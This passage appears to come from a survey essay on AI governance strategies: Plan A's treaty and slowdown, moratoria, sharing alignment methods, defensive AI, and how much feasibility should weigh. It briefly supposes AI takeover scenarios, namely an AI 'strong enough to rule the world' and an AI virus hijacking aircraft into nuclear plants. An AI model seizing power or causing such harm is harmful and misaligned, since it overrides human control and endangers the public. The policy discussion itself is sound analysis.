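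Published research would survive the destruction of data centres. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency used in MIRI's timetable, four years of better algorithms would equal having 81 times as much hardware, which could offset most of the destruction. Plan A tries to avoid this by slowing the improvement of algorithms and letting most progress come from larger training runs. Publishing everything makes this slowdown harder to enforce and gives any secret project the world's best methods, so two of the plan's four principles conflict.

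Spreading safe methods combines well with almost all the other proposals. A halt has to end with a safe method, a single project needs one before it can succeed, and a world of many AIs is easier to defend if most of them are safe. Rendall and colleagues suggest that joint research on AI safety might succeed even if other kinds of cooperation fail, because everyone has a reason to share a solution to alignment. During the Cold War, the United States similarly shared information about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because a good alignment method may also make a rival's AI more useful, whereas a lock doesn't make a rival's missiles more accurate.

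Defensive AI and a halt can help or hinder each other. Carlsmith suggests that AI could make a global pause possible by assessing risks and helping governments negotiate and monitor an agreement. But better tools will achieve little if governments lack the will to pause rather than the means. Halting too early might also prevent anyone from building the monitoring tools a halt needs. It would be better to set the limit on AI capability just above the level at which those tools work well, provided that AI at that level is still safe.

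Other pairs conflict more directly. If a government races for a decisive advantage, its rivals have good reason to treat any treaty it offers as a trick. Openness spreads better algorithms to everyone, so a halt's limits on training stop working sooner. Restraint can also do harm if only the most careful developers slow down, because their defences arrive later and less careful companies take the lead. According to the map, a failed moratorium could therefore be much worse than never attempting one.

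Turchin and colleagues look for combinations at a different level, pairing each way of making one AI safe with a way of spreading it. They think that teams of people and AI, or Drexler's services, might spread ethically, because neither has to seize power to become common. An alignment method that works only for an AI strong enough to rule the world makes for a worse combination, since using it means letting that AI rule.

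### How much feasibility should count

Some writers would discard unlikely plans at the start. *Against Coercion* (2026) accepts that freezing AI development is the safest choice in the abstract, but only if the freeze is permanent and universal. It adds that every effort to slow development has failed so far, and proposes instead that humans and AIs form a "Synthetic Social Contract" from which both would benefit. Rendall and colleagues also suggest, more cautiously, that channelling AI's development may be more feasible than restricting it. There is a good practical case for discarding unlikely plans early, because researchers and officials have limited time and a treaty gives no protection if nobody will sign it.

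The opposing view is that feasibility depends on events. In 2019 Turchin and colleagues thought governments would never empower an agency to shut down AI laboratories based on theory alone, but might do so after a spectacular accident, such as an AI virus hijacking hundreds of aircraft and crashing them into nuclear power plants. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* also predicts that feasibility will change, and argues that the point at which a moratorium serves a country's own interests may be closer than people commonly assume.

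Kokotajlo gives the example of American and Soviet officials planning a war together only a few years after the Soviet Union had cooperated with Nazi Germany and attacked Poland and Finland. Soviet spies were still trying to steal the secrets of the atomic bomb at the time. *Introducing Plan A* cites the economist Milton Friedman's argument that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready will shape the future. On this view, a detailed treaty is worth writing even if no government would sign it today.

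The events of 2026 provide some evidence for each side. The attack on Hugging Face helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown, but by early December governments had accepted no binding limit on AI's development. This suggests that a moderate warning may not be enough to change policy. It doesn't refute the idea that a disaster would, because the attack was far milder than the hijacking of aircraft.

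*AI 2040* puts the chance that governments adopt Plan A, or something like it, at between 5% and 20%. Greenblatt concludes that most effort should go into improving Plans C and D, which need much less political will. This can make sense even for someone who thinks Plan A is by far the best. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Plan A carries a 7% risk and the alternative 40%. A campaign that raised the chance of Plan A from 5% to 8% would lower the overall risk by about one percentage point. If the same effort could instead cut the risk from 40% to 35% in a scenario that is 50% likely, it would lower the overall risk by 2.5 points. The campaign would be the better use of effort if it could raise the chance of Plan A by ten points, which would lower the overall risk by about 3.3 points.

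Feasibility is therefore a good guide to how much effort a plan deserves, but a low chance of success doesn't by itself justify giving it none. It also matters whether a plan would still help if people carried out only half of it. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes Greenblatt's view that Plan A is fairly robust to being done badly, because checking what developers do and making their research public would be useful even without the rest. Chip tracking and outside evaluators would also be useful on their own. By contrast, a half-finished national project would leave a race that nobody has won, and a partial moratorium may slow only the people who were already being careful.
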